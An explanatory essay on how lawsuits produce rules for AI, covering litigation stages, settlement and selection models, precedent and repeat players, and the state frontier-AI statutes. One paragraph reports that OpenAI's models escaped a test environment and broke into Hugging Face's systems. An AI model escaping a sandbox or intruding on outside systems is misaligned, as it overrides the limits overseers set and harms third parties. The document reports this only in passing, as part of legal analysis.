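# How lawsuits govern AI, and what determines the rules they produce

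## How a lawsuit produces a rule, and which statutes it stands in for

Lawsuits are one way a society governs a technology. A person or government that blames a company for harm asks a court for money or an order, and the outcome can change how that company and its competitors behave, even where no legislature has acted. A good part of US law on artificial intelligence (AI) is developing this way. Legislators across the country introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025, and most never became law. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, a student review of the main court cases, found that where no statute covers AI, judges are applying doctrines much older than the technology.

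These rules depend on who got hurt, who could afford to sue and which cases settled, since nobody designs them as a set. AI developers usually have far more money and legal experience than the people who sue them, so they may steer the law away from rules that would reduce serious harm at their expense. Litigation may also fail to produce such rules for reasons that have little to do with money. For instance, a court generally needs an injury before it can act. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know where in a lawsuit a rule can appear.

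### From complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Ruiz has diabetes and uses an AI agent, a program that answers questions and also acts on its user's accounts and devices. The agent reorders her supplies and updates her insulin pump's settings. One night it misreads a message from her clinic and raises her dose. Ruiz has a seizure that leaves her with lasting injuries, and she sues the agent's developer.

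The suit starts with a complaint, which sets out what happened, which legal duties the developer broke and what Ruiz wants. Suppose she wants $2 million and an order that the agent never again change a dose without asking. Many terms of service, however, send disputes to a private arbitrator. If a judge enforces such a clause, the case will produce no rule for other companies, because the arbitrator's decision binds only the parties. In federal court she also needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury. Her hospital bills give her standing to seek the money but may not give her standing to seek the order. If she has already got rid of the agent, a judge can find that she faces no further danger from it and so can't demand a redesign.

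The developer then files a motion to dismiss, arguing that Ruiz would have no claim even if every fact in her complaint were true, perhaps because software is not a product or because the agent's output is protected speech. The judge takes her facts as given and decides only the legal question. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on such a motion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot heavily. Chelle and Ahmad recount that the judge let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed and was wary of extending free-speech protection to a chatbot's output so early in the case.

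If Ruiz's claim survives, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery matters a great deal to Ruiz because only the developer knows whether its testers saw the agent change medical settings and what they did about it. Costs also climb at this stage. Judges often let a company mark what it hands over as confidential, so the public may never read the most useful documents in the case.

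After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact for a jury. OpenAI won this way in 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over false output from ChatGPT. The Georgia court gave weight to the product's repeated disclaimers, according to Chelle and Ahmad. Other companies can also learn from a defendant's win, in this case presumably to keep their disclaimers.

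The two sides can settle at any point, which ends the suit by agreement, without a ruling on who was right. Economists have models of which disputes settle and which go to trial. If the case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the developer is liable and how much it owes. Juries seldom give reasons, so a developer that lost a $2 million verdict would learn that the jurors blamed it, but not which version of the agent would have satisfied them.

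The loser can appeal. Appellate judges review the lower court's proceedings for legal errors, without hearing the witnesses again, and usually explain their decisions in writing. So the clearest rules tend to come from appeals, the last stage, and a settlement at any earlier stage prevents them. The companies in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, as Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* reported, so that case will probably never reach an appeal.

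### Three routes from a suit to changed conduct

A precedent is a published ruling that later courts must or may follow. Suppose Ruiz wins on appeal, and the court holds that software controlling a medical device is a product. Every trial court under that appellate court must now apply the holding to every developer, including those that have never heard of Ruiz, and it stays law until a higher court overrules it, the same court changes course or a legislature steps in. Courts in other states may follow it or not. A trial judge's ruling is much weaker. The *Garcia* order binds nobody outside that case, although lawyers elsewhere can cite it and other judges may find it persuasive. (There is a further wrinkle. Injury law is mostly state law, so a federal court that decides such a case is often predicting what the state's own judges would hold, and the state's supreme court can later disagree.)

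Conduct terms are the parts of a settlement or order that require a company to change what it does, rather than what it pays. They can be very exact, which a precedent almost never is, and can even set the wording of the prompt that asks Ruiz to approve a new dose. But they bind only the company that agreed to them or was ordered to follow them, not its competitors. In a private settlement, conduct terms are part of a contract. They last as long as the parties agreed and may be secret, and if the developer breaks them, Ruiz has to go back to court to enforce them. If the judge enters the settlement as a court order, it becomes a consent judgment, which often runs for a fixed number of years, and the court can punish a breach as contempt. A judge can also impose conduct terms after a trial without the company's agreement. Such an injunction lasts until its stated end date, or until a court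 changes or lifts it.

Then there are the precautions that companies take because they expect to pay for injuries. These need no ruling and no agreement, and firms that nobody has sued may take them as well. Say that asking for confirmation before a change of dose would cost a developer $2 million a year in engineering and lost customers, and would prevent 15 injuries a year at $400,000 each. If every injured user recovered in full, the step would save the developer $6 million, and it would add the step. If only one in four recovered, the saving would fall to $1.5 million. A developer that looked only at its legal bill would then leave the step out, though it would still prevent $6 million of harm. In general the precaution pays for the company when

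B < q × n × L

where B is its yearly cost, n the number of injuries it prevents, L the loss from each injury, and q the share of those losses that the company ends up paying. Much of what litigation can do for safety depends on q.

Expected liability is not legally binding. It influences companies only while they expect to be held liable, and one appellate ruling in the industry's favor could remove most of that expectation. Its influence is also hard for outsiders to observe, because companies seldom announce which features they added on their lawyers' advice.

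### Kinds of claim, and ways of grouping them

Ruiz would probably plead several claims, including negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the inequality above with q set to one, so negligence law requires the precautions that a company would take if it expected to pay for all the harm it could prevent.

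Product liability holds a seller responsible for defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings, in some versions even if the seller took all reasonable care. Consumer-protection claims rest on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Ruiz, for example, might point to an advertisement that called the agent safe for medical use. Some consumer statutes provide for statutory damages, a fixed sum the company owes for each violation even without proof of financial loss.

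When many people have the same complaint, one or a few of them can sue on behalf of the whole group in a class action. A judge must approve any settlement, and the result generally binds all members who do not opt out. Physical injuries differ too much from person to person to fit this form well, so large groups of federal injury cases more often go into multidistrict litigation, where one judge handles the pretrial work for all of them but each remains a separate case. The judge may hold test trials of single cases, called bellwether trials, to help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth.

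An attorney general suit is a civil case that a state's chief law officer brings on behalf of the state or its residents. Attorneys general can seek penalties and terms governing a developer's conduct without waiting for an injured person to hire a lawyer, and the developer cannot end their suit by paying Ruiz.

### The statutes in force and the bills in Congress

How much these old claims matter depends on what legislatures already require. As of December 2026, three states have passed general statutes on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but Congress has not.

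California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its strictest duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they deploy a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

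This does very little for Ruiz. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Her seizure might count as a reportable incident if officials saw it as a loss of control over the model that caused bodily injury, but a report would bring her no money. The act leaves existing rights and remedies intact, so she can still sue for negligence. Her lawyer would probably try to show the jury the developer's published framework as evidence of how much care the company itself thought necessary.

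The reporting duty also misses some events that safety researchers fear more than a faulty insulin dose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

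From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report qualifying incidents within 72 hours. The version the governor signed in December 2025 gave private parties no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A later amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

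Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, with the same $1 million and $3 million caps, and again only the attorney general can enforce it. It also requires a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) described as having no counterpart in California or New York. The duties on safety frameworks and audits begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

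In Congress, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier safety proposals that were pending in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its provisions would take effect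 only after 18 months.

The Trump administration has mostly preferred liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). However, Hashim and colleagues note that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. There may also not be enough existing law to rely on. Eastland found few precedents on whether the company that built the model or the one that deployed it pays when an agent causes damage. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to a program acting on its own. An agent may do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according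 to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Two further bills, neither of which has become law, are meant to fill that gap by changing the legal claims available. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further on the standard of care. According to Stanciuc's summary, it would make developers liable for harm even if they had been reasonably careful.

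The European Union started with legislation rather than lawsuits. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a European court is less often the first public body to ask whether a developer tested its model. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement. That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, requires no proof of fault, and lets judges presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A plaintiff like Ruiz, hurt in Europe by an agent that went on sale in 2027, would not have to argue that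 software is a product.

### Which rules count as safety-relevant

Many rules that come out of lawsuits don't make anyone safer. A safety-relevant rule is one that lowers the risk of serious harm by governing how a system is designed, tested, monitored or released. Serious harm here includes a single death, as well as the larger-scale harms that SB 53 covers.

Ruiz wants an order requiring the agent to ask before it changes a dose. That order qualifies because it changes the design at the point where the injury happened. A duty to test a model for a specific harm before release also qualifies. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety advocate, told Axios that the chatbot suits could lead to testing requirements of this kind, but conceded that these would be narrower than the broad safety testing some people want.

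A licence fee does not qualify. If a court or a settlement makes a developer pay authors for the books it trained on, the developer can still release the same model unchanged. A privacy notice does not qualify either, because it tells users what data the company collects without changing how the system runs. Both may still be good rules. Reporting duties are harder to classify, and the sensible test is probably whether the developer has to look for something it would otherwise have missed. A duty to report dangerous malfunctions qualifies if it makes the company watch for them, but a duty to post a general statement about responsible AI would not.

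## Models of which disputes settle and which go to trial

The clearest rules come from appeals, so the rules that lawsuits produce depend heavily on which cases the parties decline to settle. Economists have modeled that decision since the early 1970s. In most of their models, the parties negotiate over a single sum of money, and each side compares that sum with what it expects from a trial.

### The condition for a trial

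Ruiz, the injured user of the AI agent, wants $2 million. Say she puts her chance of winning at 60%, a trial would cost her $250,000, and settling would cost her $50,000 in lawyers' time. She then expects to net $950,000 from a trial ($1.2 million minus $250,000), so she needs a settlement of at least $1 million to do as well after her settlement costs. The developer has the same costs but puts her chance at 50%. It expects a trial to cost it $1.25 million, so it will pay up to $1.2 million to settle. Any sum between $1 million and $1.2 million suits both sides. If the developer puts her chance at only 30%, its limit drops to $800,000, which is below her minimum, and they go to court.

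In general, let J be the damages, and let Pp and Pd be the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. A trial costs them Cp and Cd, and a settlement costs them Sp and Sd. The least the plaintiff will accept is PpJ − Cp + Sp, and the most the defendant will pay is PdJ + Cd − Sd. No settlement can satisfy both if

PpJ − Cp + Sp > PdJ + Cd − Sd.

Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, this becomes

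Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J.

This is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition. For Ruiz, the right-hand side is $400,000 divided by $2 million, or 0.2, so her case goes to trial only if her estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the developer's by more than 20 percentage points.

Trial is more likely when the plaintiff rates her chances of winning higher than the defendant does. A strong case doesn't lead to trial by itself. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003) explains that a defendant who agrees the plaintiff will probably win pays more to settle. Larger claims also make trial more likely, because the same disagreement is worth more money. If Ruiz were suing for $20 million with unchanged costs, a gap of just over 2 percentage points between the two sides' estimates would be enough to prevent settlement. (Legal costs usually grow with the claim, which makes trial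 less likely.) Fear of risk makes settlement more likely. If Ruiz has hospital bills to pay and would give up $300,000 for certainty, her minimum falls to $700,000, and she settles even with the developer that gives her a 30% chance.

### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models how the two sides form their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. It places every dispute on a line according to how the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on that line, y*, and the plaintiff would win any dispute to the right of y* and lose any to the left. Each side estimates where its dispute lies, with a normally distributed error, and uses that estimate to work out how likely the plaintiff is to win.

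*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates this with a car crash on a road with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, where each side might misjudge the speed by 5 miles per hour. If the driver was doing 50, one side may think 45 and the other 55, but both know she was speeding, so they settle. If she was doing 30, she may think 25 and the other side 35, so each expects to win.

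How much a disagreement about the facts matters therefore depends on where the case lies. Klerman and Lee give a numerical example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning, while a defendant whose estimate lies one standard deviation to the left gives her 16%. The 34-point gap is well over Ruiz's threshold of 20. If both estimates move two standard deviations to the left, the plaintiff gives herself 2.2% and the defendant gives her 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but they settle because their estimates of her chance are only about 2 points apart.

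If both sides estimate very accurately, only disputes extremely close to y* can still produce a large enough gap. About as many disputes fall just above y* as just below it, so plaintiffs should win about half of the trials. This holds wherever the standard lies and whatever mix of disputes arises.

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman 2016) provided formal proofs over thirty years later. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee 2014) had already dealt with the claim about inferences in the last row below.

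| Hypothesis | Claim | Result as theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Lee and Klerman proved it; it also holds in the main private-information models |
| Fifty-percent limit | As estimates become more accurate, plaintiffs' share of trial wins approaches 50% | Lee and Klerman proved it for equal stakes |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' share of trial wins is closer to 50% than if every dispute went to trial | True for some mixes of disputes and levels of accuracy, false for others |
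| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more to lose wins more than half of trials | Lee and Klerman proved it for the limit of accurate estimates |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the legal standard | Klerman and Lee showed that it is false under plausible assumptions |

The 50% figure that made the article famous is probably the wrong thing to take from it. Priest and Klein thought real litigation was close to the limit because only about 1% of US cases went to trial, and they assumed the other 99% settled. But judges end many of those cases on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the true settlement rate at around two-thirds. Priest and Klein also took (C − S)/J to be about one-third, because plaintiffs' lawyers usually charge a third of what they win. These lawyers take the same share of a settlement, however, so the fee doesn't make a trial more expensive than settling.

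The selection effect, the difference between the disputes that reach a ruling and all the disputes that arose, remains after these corrections. Scholars still disagree about how much it hides changes in the law. If a court makes it easier for plaintiffs to win, then in Priest and Klein's limit the parties settle on new terms, a different set of close cases goes to trial, and plaintiffs still win half. Klerman and Lee argue that the win rate can reveal the change away from the limit, where selection is only partial. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, considers this too optimistic because it is hard to tell in practice whether the necessary conditions hold.

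### When a loss costs more than the damages

So far a verdict costs the developer exactly what Ruiz receives. A real loss can cost far more, since, as Shavell notes, a firm may expect one defeat to invite a string of further suits. Ruiz has only one case and gains nothing from the next plaintiff's. (Parties that expect many similar cases are what the legal scholar Marc Galanter called repeat players.) If a loss costs the defendant αJ instead of J, the most it will pay rises to αPdJ + Cd − Sd, and the condition for a trial becomes

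Pp − αPd > (C − S)/J.

If a claim is for $10 million and a trial costs each side $1 million more than settling, C − S is $2 million and the right-hand side is 0.2. Suppose the plaintiff estimates her chance of winning at 0.6 and the developer estimates it at 0.3. At α = 1 the left-hand side is 0.3, so they go to trial. At α = 5 it is 0.6 − 1.5, or −0.9, so they settle. The plaintiff would then accept as little as $5 million, and the developer would pay up to $16 million, although she could win at most $10 million in court.

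Some cases go to trial even at α = 5. If the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 0.4 and the developer puts it at 0.03, the left-hand side is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, which is still above 0.2. But the developer is almost sure it will win this case. With these costs, a developer at α = 5 goes to trial only if it puts the plaintiff's chance below 16%, however confident the plaintiff is. If the developer's lawyers judge their cases well, the courts will mostly hear disputes that the developer wins, and the precedents will come from those disputes. This can happen without the developer outspending anyone, as long as it has more future cases than the plaintiff.

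Future cases can also make a developer less willing to settle. Shavell points out that a defendant may want a trial to look tough and discourage other suits. Suppose news of a $5 million settlement would attract new claims costing the developer $12 million. The most it will pay now drops from $16 million to $4 million. The plaintiff still wants $5 million, so the case goes to trial after all. A confidential settlement lets the developer avoid both the precedent and much of the publicity, which is presumably one reason companies ask for confidentiality.

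The plaintiff can also have more at stake than the defendant. An advocacy group that wants a ruling to use in later cases would gain more than J from winning. In Priest and Klein's limit, such plaintiffs should win more than half of their trials.

### When one side knows more

Trial results can be lopsided even when both sides have the same amount at stake. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk 1984) models disputes in which one side has information that the other lacks. In the standard version, the defendant knows how likely it is to lose and the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff makes one demand, and the defendant either pays it or goes to trial. Economists call this a screening model because the demand separates defendants who pay from those who go to trial.

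Suppose half of the developers that people sue skipped the tests that would have caught the fault, and would lose at trial with probability 0.8. The other half tested carefully and would lose with probability 0.2. Damages are $10 million, a trial costs each side $1 million, and settling is free. A careless developer will pay up to $8 million plus its trial costs, or $9 million. A careful one will pay up to $3 million. The plaintiff can't tell them apart, so she has these choices:

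- Demand $3 million. Everyone pays, and she gets $3 million.
- Demand $9 million. Careless developers pay, while careful ones go to trial, where she nets $2 million minus $1 million. Her average is $5 million.
- Demand more than $9 million. Everyone goes to trial, and her average is $4 million.

The plaintiff does best by demanding $9 million, so only the careful developers go to trial. Plaintiffs win 20% of these trials, but would have won 50% if every case had been tried. Shavell gives a more extreme example, in which 99% of defendants were negligent and the remaining 1% hold evidence that clears them. Plaintiffs demand roughly the full damages, so only the innocent 1% refuse to settle, and defendants win every trial.

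The result reverses if the claims and costs stay the same but the plaintiff knows her chances and the developer makes the offer without knowing them. The developer's best offer is then $1 million. Plaintiffs with weak cases accept it and those with strong cases refuse, so plaintiffs win 80% of trials. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proved the general result in the title, and also showed that the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial. Gelbach extended Shavell's result to the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, even where both sides' beliefs are very accurate.

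One side rarely knows everything. Ruiz knows what the agent showed her that night, and the developer may have logs of the same events. Klerman and colleagues modeled disputes in which the two sides have overlapping information and found that close cases again tend to go to trial. But the win rate can still be far from 50%, because the side that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can settle most of the cases it would lose.

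### Failed bargains and terms other than money

The Landes-Posner-Gould condition assumes efficient bargaining, which means that the parties settle whenever some sum would suit both. Klerman and Lee regard this as much less obvious than the converse, that they go to trial when no such sum exists. The assumption fails in the screening example if the careful developers' probability of losing is changed to 0.5. The plaintiff, who can't tell which kind of developer she faces, then expects a trial to bring her $5.5 million on average, and a careful developer would pay up to $6 million to avoid one. Both would do better with a settlement of $5.8 million than with a trial. However, demanding $9 million brings her $6.5 million on average, because careless developers pay in full, so she makes the higher demand and goes to trial against the careful ones.

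All of these models also treat money as the only settlement term, which is a serious limitation here because it leaves out conduct terms such as Ruiz's demand that the agent ask before changing a dose. On the earlier figures, with one injured user in four recovering damages, that step costs the developer $500,000 a year more than it saves, so a three-year term would cost it $1.5 million. The developer would pay at most $1.2 million to end her case, so Ruiz couldn't get the term even if she accepted no money in the settlement. She has also stopped using the agent, so the term would protect other users, who have no part in the negotiation.

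Shavell points out that the parties usually have no reason to count the effect of their case on other people's safety. This would be true of a richer plaintiff too, unless she cared about those other users. Some plaintiffs do care, or want the facts to come out in public, which raises the minimum they would accept to settle. If Ruiz valued a public trial at $300,000, her minimum would rise from $1 million to $1.3 million, and the developer's $1.2 million would no longer be enough.

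### What AI developers know

The screening model fits AI developers fairly well, since they usually know much more than plaintiffs about how they tested their systems. It implies that developers will settle the cases with damaging internal records and take the defensible ones to trial. Developers' high stakes in future cases give them the same incentive. A low win rate for plaintiffs at trial therefore would not show whether those stakes or the developers' better information was responsible, and it would not show that most claims were weak.

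Discovery narrows the gap between what the two sides know, but it need not produce more rulings. If it revealed every developer's testing record, the plaintiff in the original screening example would demand $9 million from careless developers and $3 million from careful ones. All of them would pay, and no case would go to trial. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) describes a model by Joel Sobel with a similar result, in which discovery makes trials rarer and plaintiffs better off. It also reviews a model by Joel Schrag in which negligent defendants make the same settlement offers as careful ones, because an offer that revealed their negligence would lead the plaintiff to investigate further.

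Settlement also affects what people outside the case learn. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) point out in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models* that, in a screening model, the defendant's private information comes out only if bargaining fails. Shavell adds that a firm with a defective product may pay extra to keep the defect secret. The plaintiff may not mind, but other customers lose the chance to protect themselves.

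Settlements can still make developers more careful without any ruling. In the original example, a careless developer pays $9 million per claim, while a careful one expects to pay $3 million, including its trial costs. That $6 million difference gives developers a reason to test, but it depends on how common plaintiffs think carelessness is. If fewer than a quarter of developers are careless, the plaintiff does better to demand $3 million from everyone. All developers accept, so careless ones pay no more than careful ones. Developers then lose that reason to test, at least until enough of them stop testing to make the $9 million demand worthwhile again.

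Shavell doubts that settlement deprives the law of much, since courts need only a tiny fraction of disputes to develop it. A single appeal could indeed decide whether an AI agent is a product. But if developers choose which cases reach a ruling, courts would have fewer chances to say which omissions are unacceptable, because the developers responsible for them would usually settle. Competitors could still learn from a careful developer's victory which precautions were enough.

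## Models of how repeated litigation shapes legal rules

A precedent changes what later plaintiffs can expect to win, so it affects which disputes people bring and which they settle. In the late 1970s several economists argued that this feedback gets rid of bad rules even if judges aren't trying to. Galanter had already given reasons to expect it to favor whoever is in court most often.

### Why harmful rules might not last

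In these models, a rule is efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Asking users to confirm a change of dose costs the developer of Ruiz's agent $2 million a year and prevents $6 million of harm. A rule that excuses developers who skip this step is therefore inefficient.

*Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998), a survey of this literature, recounts the argument that started it, which Rubin made in a 1977 paper. Only cases that reach a ruling can change the law, and parties with equal stakes usually settle. But an inefficient rule makes the stakes unequal, because one side will lose more under it in future cases than the other side will gain.

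Suppose the plaintiff is a health insurer that pays for all of these injuries, and both sides give it an even chance of overturning the rule. Counting only the next year, that chance is worth $3 million to the insurer (half of $6 million) on top of any damages, and its expected cost to the developer is $1 million. The $2 million difference is more than the $400,000 they would save by settling, so they go to court. If the law already required the step and the developer wanted to overturn that rule, the developer would expect to gain $1 million and the insurer to lose $3 million, so they would settle and the efficient rule would survive.

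George Priest reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. Inefficient rules leave larger losses to fight over, and under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, a larger claim makes trial more likely for any given disagreement about the outcome. His argument applies even if the plaintiff expects no future cases.

Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, combines this selection with the preferences of judges. Let aE and aI be the yearly chances that someone litigates an efficient and an inefficient rule, and let pE and pI be the chances that the judge then replaces it with its opposite. In the long run, the share of rules that are efficient is

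aI pI / (aI pI + aE pE).

If people litigate 30% of inefficient rules and 10% of efficient ones each year, and judges decide by tossing a coin, 75% of rules end up efficient. If judges instead replace 60% of the efficient rules they see but only 20% of the inefficient ones, the share falls to 50%. Settlement can lower it further. If judges toss a coin but the companies that benefit from inefficient rules settle so many challenges that only 5% of those rules reach a judge each year, the efficient share falls to 33%.

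William Landes and Richard Posner objected in 1979 that a challenge can also strengthen a precedent. If the insurer loses, the next plaintiff has two rulings to overcome instead of one. The objection also applies to Miceli's formula, which assumes that the chance of replacing a rule stays the same however often courts have upheld it. If repeated rulings cut the chance of overturning an inefficient rule from 50% to 10%, and nothing else changed, the share of rules that are efficient would drop from 75% to 38%. Rubin accepts that this strengthening of precedent greatly weakens the pressure toward efficiency.

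The example's result also depends on the plaintiff being an insurer. Ruiz gains nothing from next year's rule, but an even chance that she gets it overturned has an expected cost to the developer of $1 million (half of $2 million), so they settle and the bad rule stays. Jack Hirshleifer generalized this in 1982, arguing that the law comes to favor whichever side can more easily organize and pay for litigation, whether or not the resulting rules are efficient. Rubin's *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982) adopted the same view, and the 1998 survey concludes that these models failed to explain why judge-made law would be efficient. Users in the example have three times as much at stake as the developer, but the 15 people the agent will injure next year can hardly hire a lawyer together, because they don't know they will be injured.

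### Galanter's repeat players

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter 1974) defines a repeat player as a party that has had many similar cases and expects more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter is a party whose claim is too large relative to the party's size, or too small relative to the cost of pursuing it, to handle as routine business. Most parties fall between these extremes. The terms don't simply mean rich and poor, since a wealthy criminal defendant is usually a one-shotter.

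Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players. They write the contract and keep records with future disputes in mind, as a developer does when it puts an arbitration clause in its terms of service. They have specialists on hand, so each new case costs little to start, and they get to know court staff. They have a reputation to protect, which makes their threats to go to trial believable. They can take gambles that will average out over many cases, whereas Ruiz, who has only one case, has to avoid the worst outcome.

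The other four advantages concern the rules themselves. A repeat player can lobby for rules that favor it, and it can litigate for a favorable rule rather than for the best result in the case at hand. It can tell from experience which rules will change behavior and which will remain symbolic. It can also pay for the rules it likes to be put into practice.

Repeat players' ability to litigate for favorable rules matters most here. Galanter expected them to settle cases likely to set bad precedent for them and take to judgment or appeal those likely to set good precedent. One-shotters would trade the chance of a good rule for money, so precedent would come to favor repeat players. His best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of car dealers who sued manufacturers under a law on good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled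 for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its staff. Manufacturers could settle where the facts favored the dealer, and defend and appeal where they didn't. This required both money and a steady supply of cases.

Galanter presented this as conjecture and gave several reasons why it might not happen. Few disputes are about what the rule should be. An insurance company's employees may take a large claim to trial because settling would put their careers at risk, even if settling is better for the company. Where lawyers tell each other what cases settled for, as they did in car-accident claims, settlements also gain some value as precedent.

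Galanter's figures on the US government, the country's most experienced litigant, are also a reason for some caution. The government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. Yet it won about 70% of the appeals it brought, compared with about two-thirds for all appellants. That advantage is small given how selectively the government appealed, perhaps because the Court also chooses which appeals to hear.

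Galanter compared four remedies: new rules, better-equipped courts, more and better legal services, and a reorganization of the parties. According to Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary of the essay, he expected most from organizing one-shotters into groups that could act together, because that was most likely to bring about the other changes. For example, an association of insulin-pump users would have to consider next year's injuries, so it would bargain more like the insurer than like Ruiz.

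### A record of one hundred claims

Suppose 100 users sue a developer because its AI agent changed doses. In 40 strong claims, the agent made the change without asking, and the plaintiff would win 80% of the time at trial. In 60 weak claims, the user approved the agent's request without reading it, and the plaintiff would win 15% of the time. If all 100 went to trial, plaintiffs would win 32 strong claims and 9 weak ones, 41 in total.

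Now suppose the developer lets only 4 strong and 20 weak claims reach judgment and settles the other 76. Plaintiffs can expect to win about 3 of the strong claims and 3 of the weak ones, or 6 out of 24. If the settled claims had also reached judgment, plaintiffs would have won about 35 of them, or 46%. But a later judge who took the 24 decided cases as typical would infer that plaintiffs deserve to lose three-quarters of such suits and that the usual plaintiff is someone who approved the change, and might well be quicker to dismiss the next claim.

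The written opinions would also be lopsided, since 20 of the 24 concern a developer that asked. To correct for this, the judge would need to know how many claims settled and on what facts, but confidential settlements often hide that information.

The developer can distort the win rate much more easily than it can control the law. Ruiz's lawyer may need only one good precedent, and the chance that all four strong plaintiffs lose is 0.16% (0.2⁴). After losing at trial, the developer can still pay the plaintiff to settle before an appellate court rules. But it would have to settle nearly every strong case for years, and a competitor could still lose an appeal on the same point and create a precedent that applies to both companies.

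The same record could arise without any strategy about precedent. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton 2005) presents a model in which careless defendants tend to settle and careful ones stay in court, as in the screening model. Rulings then increasingly favor the side that is both better informed and in the right. Hylton uses this to question Morton Horwitz's claim that nineteenth-century judges shaped negligence law to subsidize the railroads. Injured people may have sued without knowing whether a railroad had been careless, and the careful railroads may have kept litigating. A company could benefit even if it was no richer than the plaintiff and expected no further cases, as long as it knew more than the plaintiff about its own conduct.

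### What judges don't see

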